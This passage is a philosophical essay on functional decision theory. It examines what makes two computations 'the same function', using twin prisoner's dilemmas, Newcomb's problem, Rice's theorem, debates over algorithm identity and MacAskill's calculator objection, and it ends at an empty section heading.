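# When Two Different Computations Count as the Same Decision Function

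## Functional decision theory and what it needs from "the same function"

According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of the mathematical function that her reasoning computes, everywhere that function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories of rational choice that philosophers mostly debate. Applying the rule requires knowing when two things compute the same function. This is clear enough for two identical programs on identical machines, but much less clear for two people who think along similar lines, or for a person and somebody's rough model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general test.

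All three theories start from expected utility. The agent considers the possible outcomes of an act, weights the value of each by its probability, and picks the act with the highest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

Here $a$ is an act, the $o_j$ are outcomes, $U$ is how much the agent values each outcome, and $x$ is what she has observed. The hooked arrow means "if I did $a$, this outcome would occur". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the dispute is entirely about how to interpret that arrow.

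Their opening example is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, each cares only about her own payoff, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

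A CDT agent counts only what her act causes and holds everything else fixed, including her twin's choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000p$ dollars, and defecting is worth $1,001,000p + 1,000(1-p)$, or $1,000,000p + 1,000$. Defecting is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever $p$ is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1,000 dollars.

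An EDT agent treats her own act as evidence. She cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would be good news, since her twin would almost certainly have cooperated too. An FDT agent also cooperates, but because she believes that she and her twin are carrying out the same reasoning, so its outcome determines what both of them do.

EDT and FDT agree here but disagree about a blackmail case that Levinstein and Soares describe in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out the truth and sends her a letter, which he had resolved to send only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is clean and she will pay him $1,000, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Given the letter, paying is proof that the house is clean, so the EDT agent pays. The FDT agent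 refuses, because whether the house has termites does not depend on the output of anybody's decision function, and paying leaves her $1,000 worse off either way. FDT therefore needs a relation that is wider than causation, so that it includes the twin, but narrower than correlation, so that it excludes the termites.

### The exact copy

The easiest case is a twin who is a perfect copy, running the same deterministic program with the same beliefs and preferences on the same problem. The two copies cannot choose differently, so two of the four cells in the table cannot occur. The choice is then between $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting. Later cases each make the copy imperfect in some respect, and this case is the benchmark for them.

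Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, diagram the same situation for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. A single node represents the algorithm, with arrows to the agent's act and her opponent's act, and both acts feed into the payoff. The causal version of the diagram has no node for the algorithm and no connection between the two acts.

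Even in this case, sameness depends on more than the code. A function returns the same output only when it receives the same input, and Levinstein and Soares count the agent's probabilities, utilities and observations as inputs. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, adds that place and time do not count as inputs unless the problem rewards being somewhere or acting at some moment, so a copy in another room or on another day still faces the same problem. Topper also notes that the output may be a decision to toss a coin, so two copies who both decide to toss can act differently even though their decision functions agreed.

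Many decision theorists hold that one should defect even against a perfect copy. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published version of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz calls the advice to cooperate insane. He also remarks that a CDT agent who cared about her twin's fate as much as her own would cooperate anyway. This disagreement is about whether FDT is right, since nobody disputes that it advises cooperating with an exact copy.

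### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation they want subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different design, each adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. A shared history could explain the match between two calculators on Earth, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a match doesn't require one, since aliens at the far end of the universe who had discovered arithmetic independently would build calculators that gave the same answer.

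Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

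The definition is stricter than its inventors' use of it. In Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle in this field, an agent may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to take only the closed box, arguing that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. They concede that the predictor does not literally implement that function, but she has an accurate mental representation of it, which they treat as a sort of twin inside her head. Levinstein and Soares relax the definition further by describing the twin in the prisoner's dilemma as running "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm. "The same function" therefore already covers copies, models and approximations, and nobody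 has said how poor an approximation may be before it stops counting.

A predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether she is computing the agent's decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a variant of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. This predictor may be as accurate as one who carefully models minds, but the FDT agent still takes both boxes, because the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent's function had output.

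### The formula and its missing input

Yudkowsky and Soares state the theory with the help of causal graphs, a tool that they borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's operator *do* sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything that lies downstream along the arrows, and leaves the rest alone. A CDT agent applies it to her physical act. An FDT agent applies it to the output of her decision function:

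$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

$V$ is the utility of the outcome, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes expected value, and argmax picks the act in the available set $\mathcal{A}$ with the highest expected utility. $P$ is the agent's probability distribution over both ordinary facts and the outputs of mathematical functions. For example, it contains a variable for the sum of 6288 and 1048, and should put most of the probability on 7336. $x$ is what she has observed. $G$ is a graph whose arrows show which variables change when another one does, for logical as well as causal reasons. The underlined expression on the right names the variable in the agent's model that stands for the result of the calculation she is now performing. This self-reference is workable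 because she can include the variable in her model without knowing its value, and a 1938 theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

For the exact copy, $G$ has an arrow from the function's node to the agent's act and another to the twin's act. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and yields $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" yields $1,000. If we remove the arrow to the twin and keep the payoffs the same, the twin cooperates with some fixed probability $p$. The calculation is then the same as the CDT agent's earlier one, and the recommendation changes to defecting, which comes out $1,000 ahead.

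The formula does not generate that arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if it were true, but they found no clear way to define one, so they require the graph as an input. They point out, fairly, that CDT needs a graph too. But Pearl also explained how to recover causal structure from observation and experiment, and no comparable account exists for non-causal kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". Experiments are also hard to use here. One can change a drug's dose and watch the patient, but making a program give a different answer for the same input requires altering the program, and then it computes a different function.

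Soares and Fallenstein ask how the theory can recognise that an agent and her opponent run the same algorithm, and whether it still can if the opponent's version is scrambled or written in a different programming language. They add that a perfect detector of copies would not be enough, because an opponent may match the agent only some of the time, or correlate with her without referring to her at all. Levinstein and Soares admit that a full version of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, but leave it to future work because, they say, the right dependencies are plain in all the cases they discuss. That is true of their cases, whose descriptions specify the dependencies. Later formal work has often taken the dependencies as given too. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a decision problem as including a "dependence function"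 from the agent's policy to the policies of everyone who depends on her. A copy is anyone for whom this function returns the agent's policy unchanged. By design, this definition does not distinguish an exact copy from someone who merely acts as she does in every relevant situation.

### Supposing the impossible

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. FDT needs counterpossibles because a function's output on a given input could not have been otherwise. If an agent's function in fact returns "cooperate", its returning "defect" on the same input is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to 3159. Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein's example is that the Internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This would still sound right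 after a proof that P and NP differ. In classical logic, however, anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz objects that on this basis, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty, and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He also doubts that an agent's probabilities would stay coherent under such a supposition. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks the problem is manageable because philosophers have several working accounts of counterpossibles, and most human agents can do without them. Someone who does not know which function she runs can suppose that her decision function, whichever it is, returns "defect". This is possible because she might have run a different function. Artificial agents with access to their own source code may not be able to avoid counterpossibles in this way.

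Kocurek's proposal does not settle which other systems change along with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares show why by considering a variant in which the agent asks "what if I used a different decision function?" To get Newcomb's problem right, she must also imagine that every predictor of her old function predicts as if that function had behaved like the new one, so she still has to decide which systems' behaviour changes with hers.

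### What turns on sameness

Read literally, the formula sets a very strict standard for what counts as the same function. The node's label includes all of $P$, $G$ and $x$, so two agents who differ in a single belief about tomorrow's weather have different nodes. If nothing in the graph links those nodes, each function controls only one agent's act, and intervening on the function is equivalent to intervening on the act. FDT's advice then almost always matches CDT's, differing for copied software and perfect simulations but hardly ever for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares plainly want the theory to cover more cases, since they also apply it to ten voters who reason alike and to one person's decisions on successive gym days.

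A loose standard has the opposite problem. Schwarz points out that the agent makes a supposition about what FDT recommends in general, so if FDT recommended taking both boxes, every FDT agent in history would take both. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children.

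How much this damages FDT depends on the standard for counting two computations as the same. Schwarz stipulates that the two choices were exactly the same, but a real father and son would have different memories, evidence and prospects, so a defender who takes the formula literally can say that they computed different things. But that defender then gives up most of the cooperation between similar people that made FDT attractive. Schwarz also raises a smaller, unanswered question about whether an agent who supposes that FDT gave a different output in one problem may hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If she may not, she could end up choosing an act because of what a different act achieves in another problem.

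In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent who mistakes a stranger for her copy and cooperates loses $1,000, whatever the stranger does. An agent who fails to recognise a real copy and defects loses $999,000. The ratio between these losses comes from this one set of payoffs, so it would be rash to adopt a loose standard for what counts as a copy in every case.

Several people have tried to say what the standard should be. *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, separates algorithms that are equivalent though built differently from functions that are correlated without being equivalent. *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, on the same forum, makes dependence a matter of those correlations that the choice of an agent's source code cannot confound. That would explain the eye-colour case: rewriting a blue-eyed agent's code changes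 which boxes she takes and leaves the prediction where it was. Some critics think the search hopeless, because they hold that no fact settles which function a physical system computes in the first place. Four criteria are worth testing, and an exact copy satisfies them all:

- Logical equivalence: two processes share a function if they must give the same output for every input, whatever their code.
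- Correlation of outputs: two processes share a function to the extent that the output of one predicts the output of the other.
- Relabelling: two processes share a function if some invertible translation of inputs and outputs turns one into the other.
- Abstraction: two processes share a function if they agree once one leaves out the details that do not matter to the decision.

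## Two programs with different code and the same answers

Suppose two programs play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each receives a description of the game, including the payoffs and some facts about the opponent, and returns "cooperate" or "defect". One program, the maximiser, calculates the expected utility of each act and returns the better one. The other, the table, stores an answer for every possible description and looks up the matching one. The two programs return the same answer for every input, although they share no code and the table never calculates an expected utility.

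Programs are extensionally identical if they have the same outputs for the same inputs. For programs $p$ and $q$,

$$p \equiv q \iff p(x) = q(x)\ \text{ for every input } x$$

Two programs also agree on an input if neither ever finishes on it. The definition assumes a shared notation, so a calculator that writes its answers in Roman numerals would not count as extensionally identical to an ordinary one until somebody supplied a translation. Extensionally identical programs are also intensionally identical if they reach their outputs by the same procedure. The maximiser and the table are therefore extensionally identical but intensionally different.

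Insertion sort and mergesort are different programs that produce the same sorted list. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Mergesort splits the list in two, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves. Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, points out that both compute the same function, yet computer scientists assign them different running times, so neither algorithm can simply be the function. To sort a thousand items, insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons on average, while mergesort needs fewer than 9,000.

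*Galois Theory of Algorithms* (Yanofsky 2010) places algorithms between programs and functions. If Ann and Bob each write a mergesort, they have written two programs for one algorithm. Quicksort, which repeatedly divides the list around a chosen item, is a different algorithm but computes the same function. Two decision-makers can therefore match in their code, their algorithm or their function, and a defender of FDT has to say which kind of match she means.

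The name "functional decision theory" suggests that a decision function is a mathematical function rather than an algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares are less definite, describing an agent's decision function as "a collection of rules and methods", which sounds more like an algorithm. But their calculators may differ in design, and they defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds to the decision itself and not to how the agent reached it. Both points favour the mathematical function. Logical equivalence, which for programs amounts to giving the same output for every input, is the natural way to make this precise.

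### Why there is no general test

No program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are extensionally identical. Given any machine $M$, meaning a program together with a fixed input, we can build a new program that ignores its own input, runs $M$, and returns "cooperate" once $M$ has stopped. If $M$ halts, the new program returns "cooperate" on every input, so it is extensionally identical to a program that always cooperates. If $M$ runs forever, the new program never returns anything, so the two are not extensionally identical. A program that could test every pair for extensional identity could therefore determine whether any given machine halts, which no program can do.

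No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program $H$ could do this. We could then write a program $D$ that applies $H$ to whatever code it receives, runs forever if $H$ outputs "halts", and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". When $D$ receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what $H$ predicts. $H$ is wrong about $D$ in either case, so $H$ cannot exist, and neither can the tester.

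The problem remains undecidable even if FDT compares only programs that always answer, on the grounds that a program that never answers isn't making decisions. Let the input be a whole number $n$, say the stake in dollars, and build a program that runs $M$ for $n$ steps, then defects if $M$ has stopped by then and cooperates otherwise. This program always answers. It matches the always-cooperate program at every stake exactly when $M$ never halts, so a general test for whether two such programs match would also solve the halting problem. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, an earlier paper by Yanofsky, deals only with primitive recursive programs, which always finish, and notes that equivalence is undecidable.

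The restriction does ensure that trying the inputs in turn will eventually reveal any mismatch, but this method can never confirm a match, because the programs might still differ on an input that hasn't been tried.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided that whether a program has it depends only on the function the program computes. No program can determine in every case whether a given program has such a property. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property (if it has the property, we can use the opposite property instead), and let $q$ be some program that has it. Given a machine $M$, we can build a program that first runs $M$ and then does whatever $q$ does. If $M$ halts, the new program computes the same function as $q$ and so has the property.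 If $M$ runs forever, the new program never answers and so lacks it. Testing the new program for the property would therefore settle whether $M$ halts.

Rice's theorem covers the property "computes the same function as this agent", so no algorithm can decide it for every program, even when the agent is fixed. The theorem also covers "cooperates in this particular game". It doesn't cover properties of the procedure. Anyone can check whether a program is shorter than a hundred lines, or whether it answers a given question within a thousand steps. Checking whether two programs have identical code is trivial, so intensional identity, at least in its strictest form, is easier to verify than extensional identity.

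The theorem is about general methods, and many particular pairs are easy to settle. A programmer who filled in the table by running the maximiser on every description can prove that the two programs agree. An agent who cannot settle whether an opponent matches her could also assign the match a probability, since the probability distribution in the FDT formula already covers mathematical claims. So undecidability does not refute logical equivalence as a criterion, because an agent can use a concept that she cannot always apply with certainty.

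### Finite tables

The proof of undecidability doesn't apply to real agents, because their inputs and memories are finite. We can compare two finite tables row by row and be certain whether they match, but this quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. An input of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of rows. At a billion comparisons a second, checking all 40-bit inputs takes about 18 minutes, and checking all 100-bit inputs takes about 40 trillion years. A hundred bits is roughly a dozen characters of text, far less than it takes to describe a prisoner's dilemma in English. Nobody could store the table for such inputs either, so a complete table that matches a sophisticated agent exists only in thought experiments. Tables for a narrow range of simple games are possible.

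When the programs are circuits, one can sometimes prove them equivalent without checking every input, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding a polynomial-time method would prove that P equals NP.

Random testing takes little compute and is often good enough. If two programs disagree on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests have less than a 1% chance of missing every disagreement. But if the programs disagree on only one input in a trillion, random tests will almost certainly miss it. This matters to an agent deciding whether to cooperate, because it needs to know whether the programs agree on one particular input.

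### The program that always cooperates

Even if we could check whatever we liked about two programs, defining logical equivalence as giving the same output on the input the agent actually faces would not work, and neither would defining it as giving the same output on every input.

An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that always cooperates. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays her $1,001,000 and cooperating pays her $1,000,000. She should defect, and CDT, EDT and FDT should all recommend this, because the program would cooperate whatever she did. But suppose she counts the program as computing her function whenever the two have the same output on this input, and draws the arrows in her graph accordingly.

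If she in fact cooperates, the outputs match, so the graph has an arrow from her function to the program's act. Setting her function to "cooperate" is then worth $1,000,000, and setting it to "defect" is worth only $1,000, since the program would supposedly defect too. She therefore cooperates, as we assumed. If she in fact defects, the outputs differ and there is no arrow. Setting her function to "defect" is then worth $1,001,000, and setting it to "cooperate" is worth $1,000,000, so she defects, as we assumed. Each choice leads to a graph in which that choice is worth more, so she can't tell from the criterion that cooperating costs her $1,000.

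The problem is more basic than the choice of payoffs. If the agent's function returns "cooperate" here, it does so as a matter of mathematics, and so does the always-cooperate program. The equality of their outputs is therefore also a mathematical truth, but it is still a coincidence, in much the same sense as the matching colour of the two pink calculators. A criterion based only on which equations are true cannot distinguish a necessary connection between two programs from two unrelated necessary truths.

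Requiring agreement on all inputs solves this problem. The agent defects against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, and the always-cooperate program doesn't, so the two programs compute different functions.

But requiring two programs to agree on every input is too strict. Suppose an otherwise perfect copy of the agent has a bug that makes it return the wrong answer whenever the stakes exceed a billion dollars. The bug has no effect in the ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma, where the two programs reach the same answer by the same steps. They are still not extensionally identical, because they disagree at higher stakes, so an agent who insists on full agreement defects against her buggy twin. If the twin reasons the same way, each gets $1,000 when both could have had $1,000,000. Any two people differ by far more than one bug, as do most successive versions of a program, so this standard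 is almost as narrow as a literal reading of the FDT formula.

An obvious compromise is to count two programs as the same if they agree over some range of relevant inputs, but the range is hard to choose. If it contains only games against copies, with payoffs of every size, an FDT agent and the always-cooperate program both cooperate in every game, so the program again counts as the same. To exclude that program, we must add games against opponents who are not copies, and to keep the buggy twin, we must leave out games with stakes above a billion dollars. Both choices are sensible, but we made them because we already knew which opponents we wanted to count. The test is useful to an agent who has independent reasons for choosing a range, but it doesn't provide those reasons.

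### What counts as the same procedure

The always-cooperate program outputs "cooperate" without considering anything, while the agent weighs her options. One could therefore require the procedures to match as well as the outputs, but this would require an account of when two procedures are the same, which computer scientists have been trying to find for decades.

The logician Richard Shore once asked for a precise equivalence relation that holds between two programs when they express the same algorithm, not merely when they compute the same function. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no such relation exists. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller, and needs three divisions for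 3 and 20. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and needs eight subtractions for the same pair. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but the subtraction version is slower, and a child who had learned to subtract but not to divide could carry out only that version. The choice of programming language can also hide the difference. On a simple machine that represents a number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program.

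Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends even more on the purpose of the comparison than on differences of opinion. Suppose one program needs the output of another as its input. We can compute and store the whole intermediate output first, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character when we need it, which is slow but takes very little. A programmer who is short of memory should count these as two algorithms, while someone with a large computer and a small problem may reasonably treat the difference as a detail. Blass and colleagues conclude that different purposes will give different notions of sameness, and that an all-purpose notion is "pie in the sky", a phrase Shore had used about his own question.

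Even for one person with one purpose, "the same algorithm" may not be a transitive relation, and so may not be an equivalence relation. Blass and colleagues show this with a pair of programs much like the maximiser and the table. One is a decision tree that asks six of 63 possible yes-or-no questions, choosing each question based on the previous answer, and then reaches a verdict. The other asks all 63 questions at once and looks up the combined answers in a table with $2^{63}$ rows. These look like very different algorithms, but a series of intermediate programs connects them. Each asks the first $k$ questions together, looks up the combined answers in a table with $2^k$ rows, and continues down the tree from there. When $k$ is 1, this is the decision tree, and when $k$ is 63, it is the full table. Changing $k$ by one seems too minor to produce a new algorithm, but 62 such changes turn the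 first program into the second.

A more everyday example comes from how Blass sorts exam papers. He divides the papers into small stacks, sorts each by insertion, and merges the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack contains one paper, and insertion sort if there is only one stack. Making the stacks slightly larger doesn't seem to change the method.

This matters for FDT because all processes attached to the same node in its graphs share one function. If sameness of procedure held between neighbours but not across the whole chain, no arrangement of nodes would represent it correctly. An agent would have to draw a line between some $k$ and $k+1$, and the advice she gets about whether to cooperate would change abruptly there, although her opponent had not changed in any important way.

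Yanofsky has replied to part of this. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* lists changes to a program that he thinks do not change the algorithm, such as swapping the order of two unrelated steps or taking the last round of a loop out of the loop. It also concedes that whether two programs are essentially the same "is really a subjective decision", which Blass and colleagues quoted against the project. In *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, Yanofsky responds by studying all the possible equivalence relations rather than a single one. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, any two programs that compute the same function count as the same algorithm. He shows that the relations in between correspond to different groups of permitted swaps between programs. This organizes the possible choices but doesn't settle which is right, so it is closer to agreeing with Blass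 and colleagues than to refuting them.

Dean examines the most promising general definition, which the computer scientist Robin Milner proposed. Under this definition, two programs carry out the same algorithm if each can simulate the other, so that the important steps of one correspond to important steps of the other in the same order. If every step must have a counterpart, the definition separates programs that everyone regards as versions of one algorithm. If a step may correspond to any finite number of steps, Dean warns, a simulation might link only the starting and finishing states, and the definition comes close to extensional identity again. He finds that the practice of computer scientists is not enough to settle which version is right, and he rejects the view that algorithms are mathematical objects at all.

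Others are more hopeful. Moschovakis (1998), in *On founding the theory of algorithms*, argues that his mathematical foundation solves the problem, and does so better than the standard approach. Middelburg (2024), in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm*, disagrees because the set-theoretic objects in Moschovakis's theory lack many of the properties that people consider essential to algorithms. He is also dissatisfied with a definition of Gurevich's, which admits some objects with almost none of those properties. Middelburg represents an algorithm as a flowchart with an interpretation of its symbols, and calls two algorithms algorithmically equivalent if each can mimic the other step by step. He proves that this relation preserves the number of steps. If we keep the inputs as they are, the two versions of Euclid's method therefore count as different algorithms, because one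 takes more steps for 3 and 20. Middelburg calls his relation only "likely" to be the appropriate one.

The dependence on purpose is less of a problem for FDT than it may appear, because the theory needs sameness only to work out what else would be different if a certain function had a different output. An opponent's memory use is irrelevant to that, and so is its speed, unless the game has a deadline. But these theories do rule out taking a ready-made definition of "the same procedure" from computer science and applying it to agents.

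### Must the procedure match?

FDT would lose its most appealing cases if it strictly required two programs to follow the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators would count as different functions if their circuits added in different ways. So would an agent and a copy rewritten to run faster, even with a proof that the rewrite never changes an answer. Mergesort and insertion sort put any list of distinct numbers into the same order because only one order is correct. Asking what would follow from a different order means supposing that both results change.

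Matching procedures would not be enough either. Suppose three programmers each produce a table. Ann fills in the rows by running the maximiser on every description. Bob has never heard of the maximiser and works out the expected utilities by hand. Carol tosses a coin for each row and, by chance, gets every answer right. The three tables are the same program, with the same code and procedure, and are extensionally identical to the maximiser. But by Yudkowsky and Soares's standards, each is related to the maximiser differently. Ann's table depends on the maximiser's function as the scribe's note depends on the calculator. Bob's resembles the aliens' calculators. Carol's resembles the pink calculator, since her coins would have landed the same way even if the maximiser's function had returned something else.

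For a table with 1,024 rows, the odds against Carol's fluke are $2^{1024}$ to one, or roughly $10^{308}$ to one, whereas a coin has an even chance of matching any single row. Agreement over many varied inputs is therefore excellent evidence that two programs share a function, while agreement on one input is very weak evidence. In both cases, the dependence comes from whatever explains the agreement, not from the agreement itself.

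One way to separate Carol's table from the others is by how its match with the maximiser can be established. Someone who knows how Ann made her table can prove that it agrees with the maximiser without working out any answers. The same is true of Bob's table, given that he applied the right formula correctly. For Carol's table, the only method is to work out both answers in each row and compare them. The match between a cooperating agent and the always-cooperate program is like Carol's, because nobody can discover it without working out what the agent does. So an agent might draw an arrow to another process when the match can be proved without working out her own answer. Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other's code need a similar kind of proof, since they have to finish it before they act. This standard is rough because a long proof can implicitly contain the calculation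 of the answer, and it is hard to say exactly when one does.

Suppose that the agent is about to play against Carol's table, and an honest informant who has checked every row tells her that it matches her own function. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating would prove that the table cooperates too. An FDT agent should apparently defect, for the same reason that she refuses to pay in the termite case. Carol's coins settled the relevant row long ago, and defecting pays $1,000 more whichever answer it contains. The agent's function does affect whether an honest informant could have told her that the table matched.

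## Two calculators that write the minus sign differently

Two computations are extensionally identical if they give the same output for every input, and comparing outputs presupposes a shared notation. William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the meaning of a device's notation is a matter of interpretation, and that FDT therefore gives no definite advice.

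MacAskill compares two calculators. One is the kind we are used to, and the other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. For 6288 plus 1048, our calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows –7336. He asks whether they are running the same algorithm.

MacAskill thinks that whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means. If it means the same in the foreign calculator's country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reports its negative, which is a different algorithm. If people in that country instead put the sign in front of positive answers and leave it off negative ones, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In his view, there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator runs.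 More generally, he believes that no physical process implements a particular algorithm until somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

He then applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent. Whether the simulation ran the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret the symbols it produced. If we choose an interpretation on which the algorithms match, the agent's graph has an arrow from her function to the prediction, and she takes one box. If we choose one on which they don't match, there is no arrow, and she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. MacAskill thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary, so FDT's recommendation is indeterminate.

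MacAskill expects the same problem to affect any account that only requires the two algorithms to be similar. He thinks the best reply would be a convincing theory of when two physical processes perform the same computation. But he points out that under most existing theories one process can perform many computations at once, so even part of the US economy might be running FDT.

### A gate that computes both AND and OR

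Philosophers of computation have a standard example of this problem. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. It emits 0–3 volts if both inputs are in that range, 7–10 volts if exactly one input is between 7 and 10, and 4–6 volts in every other case. Suppose we call anything from 4 to 10 volts "high" and anything from 0 to 3 volts "low". The gate's output is then low only when both inputs are low:

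| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as true | Reading low as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| High | Low | High | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| Low | High | High | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| Low | Low | Low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The gate computes OR if high means true and AND if low means true. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this interpretative indeterminacy, because the two readings group the voltages in the same way and differ only in what the groups stand for. They distinguish it from functional indeterminacy, which concerns the grouping itself. If we count only 7–10 volts as high and anything lower as low, the output is high when exactly one input is high, so the same gate computes "exclusive or" if high means true.

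MacAskill's calculators are a case of interpretative indeterminacy. So is an adding machine that we use for multiplication by reading every number $x$ as $2^x$, so that 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules worked this way for centuries. They add two lengths, but their scales are logarithmic, so the user reads off a product. A similar problem arises in pure mathematics with the two square roots of –1, $i$ and $-i$, which have the same structural role and so cannot be told apart by structure alone. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares AND and OR to these two roots.

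Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, reserve the term for cases where a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which one it actually computes. A system can have several readings even when there is such a fact, because something outside the system might favour one of them. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, connects a gate like the one above to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In one set-up, high voltages stand for pressure, and the arm moves if either sensor detects it. In another, low voltages stand for pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it. We explain the arm's movement by OR in the first case and by AND in the second, although the gate is the same. Shagrir concludes that facts outside the gate must make the difference.

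He thinks the relevant facts are about what the voltages represent. Other philosophers appeal to the gate's causal connections with its surroundings, or to the purposes of whoever is explaining the system. Curtis-Trudel accepts that one system can implement several computations relative to different labelling schemes, but argues that it has a unique computational identity once we fix the scheme. Still others deny that interpretation is part of computation at all, so they see no difference between the OR gate and the AND gate to explain.

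On most of these views, we could find out what the foreign calculator computes by visiting the country and seeing how people use it. If shopkeepers there hand over five coins when the display reads "–5", the sign marks a positive number. MacAskill's story leaves out how anyone uses the calculators, so it's unsurprising that we can't tell which reading is right. But in a decision problem, the outputs always have a use. The predictor uses her simulation's output to decide whether to fill a box, and the twin's choice determines how much money the agent gets.

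### Calculating a sum and then changing its sign

Defenders of FDT on LessWrong have replied that the calculators don't need to run the same algorithm. Even if the foreign minus sign means what ours does, they say, the foreign calculator computes the ordinary sum and then changes its sign. If 2 + 2 were 5, our calculator would show 5 and the foreign one would show –5, so both displays depend on the same sum.

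We could equally well say that our calculator computes the foreign function and then changes the sign back. The choice of description doesn't matter for FDT, which depends only on how the two displays would vary together, and that is the same under both.

I think the reply is right, but it stretches Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence, because only one calculator computes the shared function, while the other computes something else from that function's output.

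The argument also works for agents. Suppose that the twin's program is written in a language exactly like the agent's, except that capital and small letters swap meanings. The agent can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does. So if she supposes that her own program cooperates, she can infer that her twin's does too, without working out what she will choose. Her inference therefore meets the rough standard that distinguished Ann's and Bob's tables from Carol's.

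### Equivalence up to relabelling

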